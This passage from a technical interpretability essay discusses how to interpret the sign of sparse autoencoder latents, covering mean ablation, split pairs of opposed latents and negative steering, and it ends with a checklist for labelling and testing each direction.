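Mean ablation of the whole axis is the better choice for comparing codes because it gives the same result in all four, regardless of where a code places zero, how it scales the variable or which end it makes positive. However, the mean of 0.4 is mild praise, not neutral sentiment, and it would change with the reference set. Mean-ablating only one latent of a pair is worse, because ablating the first, for example, turns it on in hostile reviews, where the second is already active.

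*Carrying Feature Ablations* compares autoencoders trained from different random starting values by checking whether removing a latent from one has the same effect as removing its match from the other. It also tries replacing the match with a combination of up to eight latents. If one autoencoder had learned a shifted latent and the other a split pair, the comparison could fail even though both represent the axis perfectly. The shifted latent contributes 2, 1 and 0 to the three kinds of review, while the pair together contributes 1, 0 and −1, so removing them leaves different activations.

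Averaging the effects of an ablation can also hide a signed latent's influence. Suppose the probability that the model writes "recommend" rises steadily with sentiment. Zeroing the signed sentiment latent would lower this probability on glowing reviews and raise it on hostile ones, so the average effect over equal numbers of each would be close to zero.

Conversely, on the Gemma axis where uncertainty depends on distance from zero, ablation could change the output in the same direction at both ends, even though the latent's average value is zero. Guo and colleagues split an ablation's first-order effect into a part due to the latent's average value and a part due to how its value covaries with the model's sensitivity. The first part vanishes when a signed latent averages zero, so the whole first-order effect comes from the second. Reporting effects separately for inputs with positive and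 negative latent values is therefore safer.

A label usually describes both which inputs activate a latent and what the latent does to the model, but an ablation of either kind tests only the latent's effect on the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that setting a latent to zero subtracts its contribution along the decoder direction.

### Steering below zero

Subtracting a nonnegative latent's decoder direction, d, partially ablates the latent until its effective value reaches 0. If the latent is 1 on a glowing review, subtracting 0.5·d halves its effective value and subtracting d reduces it to 0. Subtracting 2·d gives an effective value of −1, which the latent's encoder can't produce.

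If the latent belongs to a split pair, subtracting 2·d moves the glowing review's activation to where hostile reviews normally lie, and the other latent could represent it with a value of 1. If the feature is one-sided, the resulting activation may be unlike anything the model computes from real text. The same subtraction can therefore remove a concept, replace it with an opposite or damage the model.

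Current practice often doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) steers with strengths of 10 and −10, and expects negative steering to weaken, remove or even invert a concept. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tries negative strengths from −0.05 to −0.75, in units of the typical activation size, and uses the strongest that makes no more than 10% of the model's answers incoherent. This limits incoherence but doesn't show at what strength steering starts to invert a concept rather than just remove it.

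*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracted a latent's direction at every step while a model solved competition mathematics problems. The latent was associated with checking an answer from several perspectives, and these checks fell from 13 to 9 per response. This is evidence that subtracting the direction suppresses checking, but not that the negative direction represents an opposite habit, and it isn't obvious what that habit would be.

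*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) examined latents for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Negative steering was much less specific than positive steering: subtracting a latent for one task often harmed others too. The paper notes that performance could fall because the intervention disrupts the task or because the steering is too strong. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would help separate these explanations.

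*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* includes that control. Its latents, from autoencoders for the language models Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, are zero within a band and can be positive or negative outside it. The experiment set each of 146 latents to seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, all within the range seen on real text, and measured the change in the log-probability of every possible next token. It then correlated the changes at the two extreme values and reversed the sign of the correlation, so a score of 1 means the two extremes have exactly opposite effects.

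| Direction or latents steered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Signed gated latents, Pythia-1B | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| Signed gated latents, SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| AbsTopK latents | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Nearly opposed pairs of nonnegative latents | −0.71 to −0.38 |
| Random directions, both ways | −0.49 to −0.35 |

The comparison with random directions matters because reversing any sufficiently small change roughly reverses its effect. At the sizes used here, moving either way along a random direction mostly did similar damage. The signed latents kept opposite effects over their normal range, so the model responds to both signs. But judges rarely saw opposite meanings in these latents, so opposite effects on the output aren't enough to show that a latent's two ends have opposite meanings.

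The paper concludes from the negative scores that the nonnegative pairs do not act as single axes. This conclusion can't hold for an ideal split pair, because its two directions are exactly opposite and would allow the same interventions as a signed latent. The experiment matched latents by how opposed their directions were, so some pairs may have been only the most opposed available rather than exactly opposite.

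Negative steering is also difficult with signed codes, because a latent's negative end may be the unwanted one. *AbsTopK* tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge by setting selected latents to negative values whenever they activate. If a signed latent is already negative on the dangerous texts, this could strengthen the knowledge it is meant to remove.

Another way to use both directions is to build a steering vector from several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) sorts latents into positive and negative ones by the difference in their mean activation between two contrasting sets of texts. For a split pair, the vector must include both latents to cover the full distance of 2 from hostile to glowing, since each accounts for half of it. A vector based on the first latent's mean difference alone would move a hostile review only as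 far as neutral.

### Checks before interpreting a sign

A few checks catch most of these errors:

1. Search for an opposed partner. Sun and colleagues' antipodality score is a quick way to find candidates. If the two latents are also never active on the same token, averages and ablations should include both.

2. Inspect the raw pre-activation where the latent is zero. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) sorts latents that have dropped out at a noun by whether their alignment is clearly negative or only near zero. In Gemma's autoencoders, many that had been active earlier were near zero, while in Mistral-7B most were negative. A negative value shows that the zero hides a difference, though not that the input has an opposite meaning. The encoder may just be keeping the latent off, as with a beekeeping latent on other farming texts.

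3. Record the sign of every match. After finding the steering bug in the toy-network audit, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, changed the code to store the size and sign of each cosine separately and to require a sign before steering. A latent that matches two features with opposite signs then stands out before any intervention. For signed latents, a fixed set of reference texts can settle the orientation before a researcher averages results across training runs.

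4. Label the two ends separately. Each description should come from texts at that end, and a judge should decide afterwards whether the two are opposites. If one end has no clear meaning, its label should stay blank. For a split pair, each description should also be able to distinguish the latent's own texts from its partner's.

5. Test each direction by intervention. The strengths should stay within the range that real inputs produce, with a random direction of the same size for comparison. A reversed result is possible, since *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which steering towards some concepts had the opposite effect. Bal recommends matching the test to the use. A latent meant for monitoring has to activate when its feature is present, and one meant for steering has to change the output in the intended direction.
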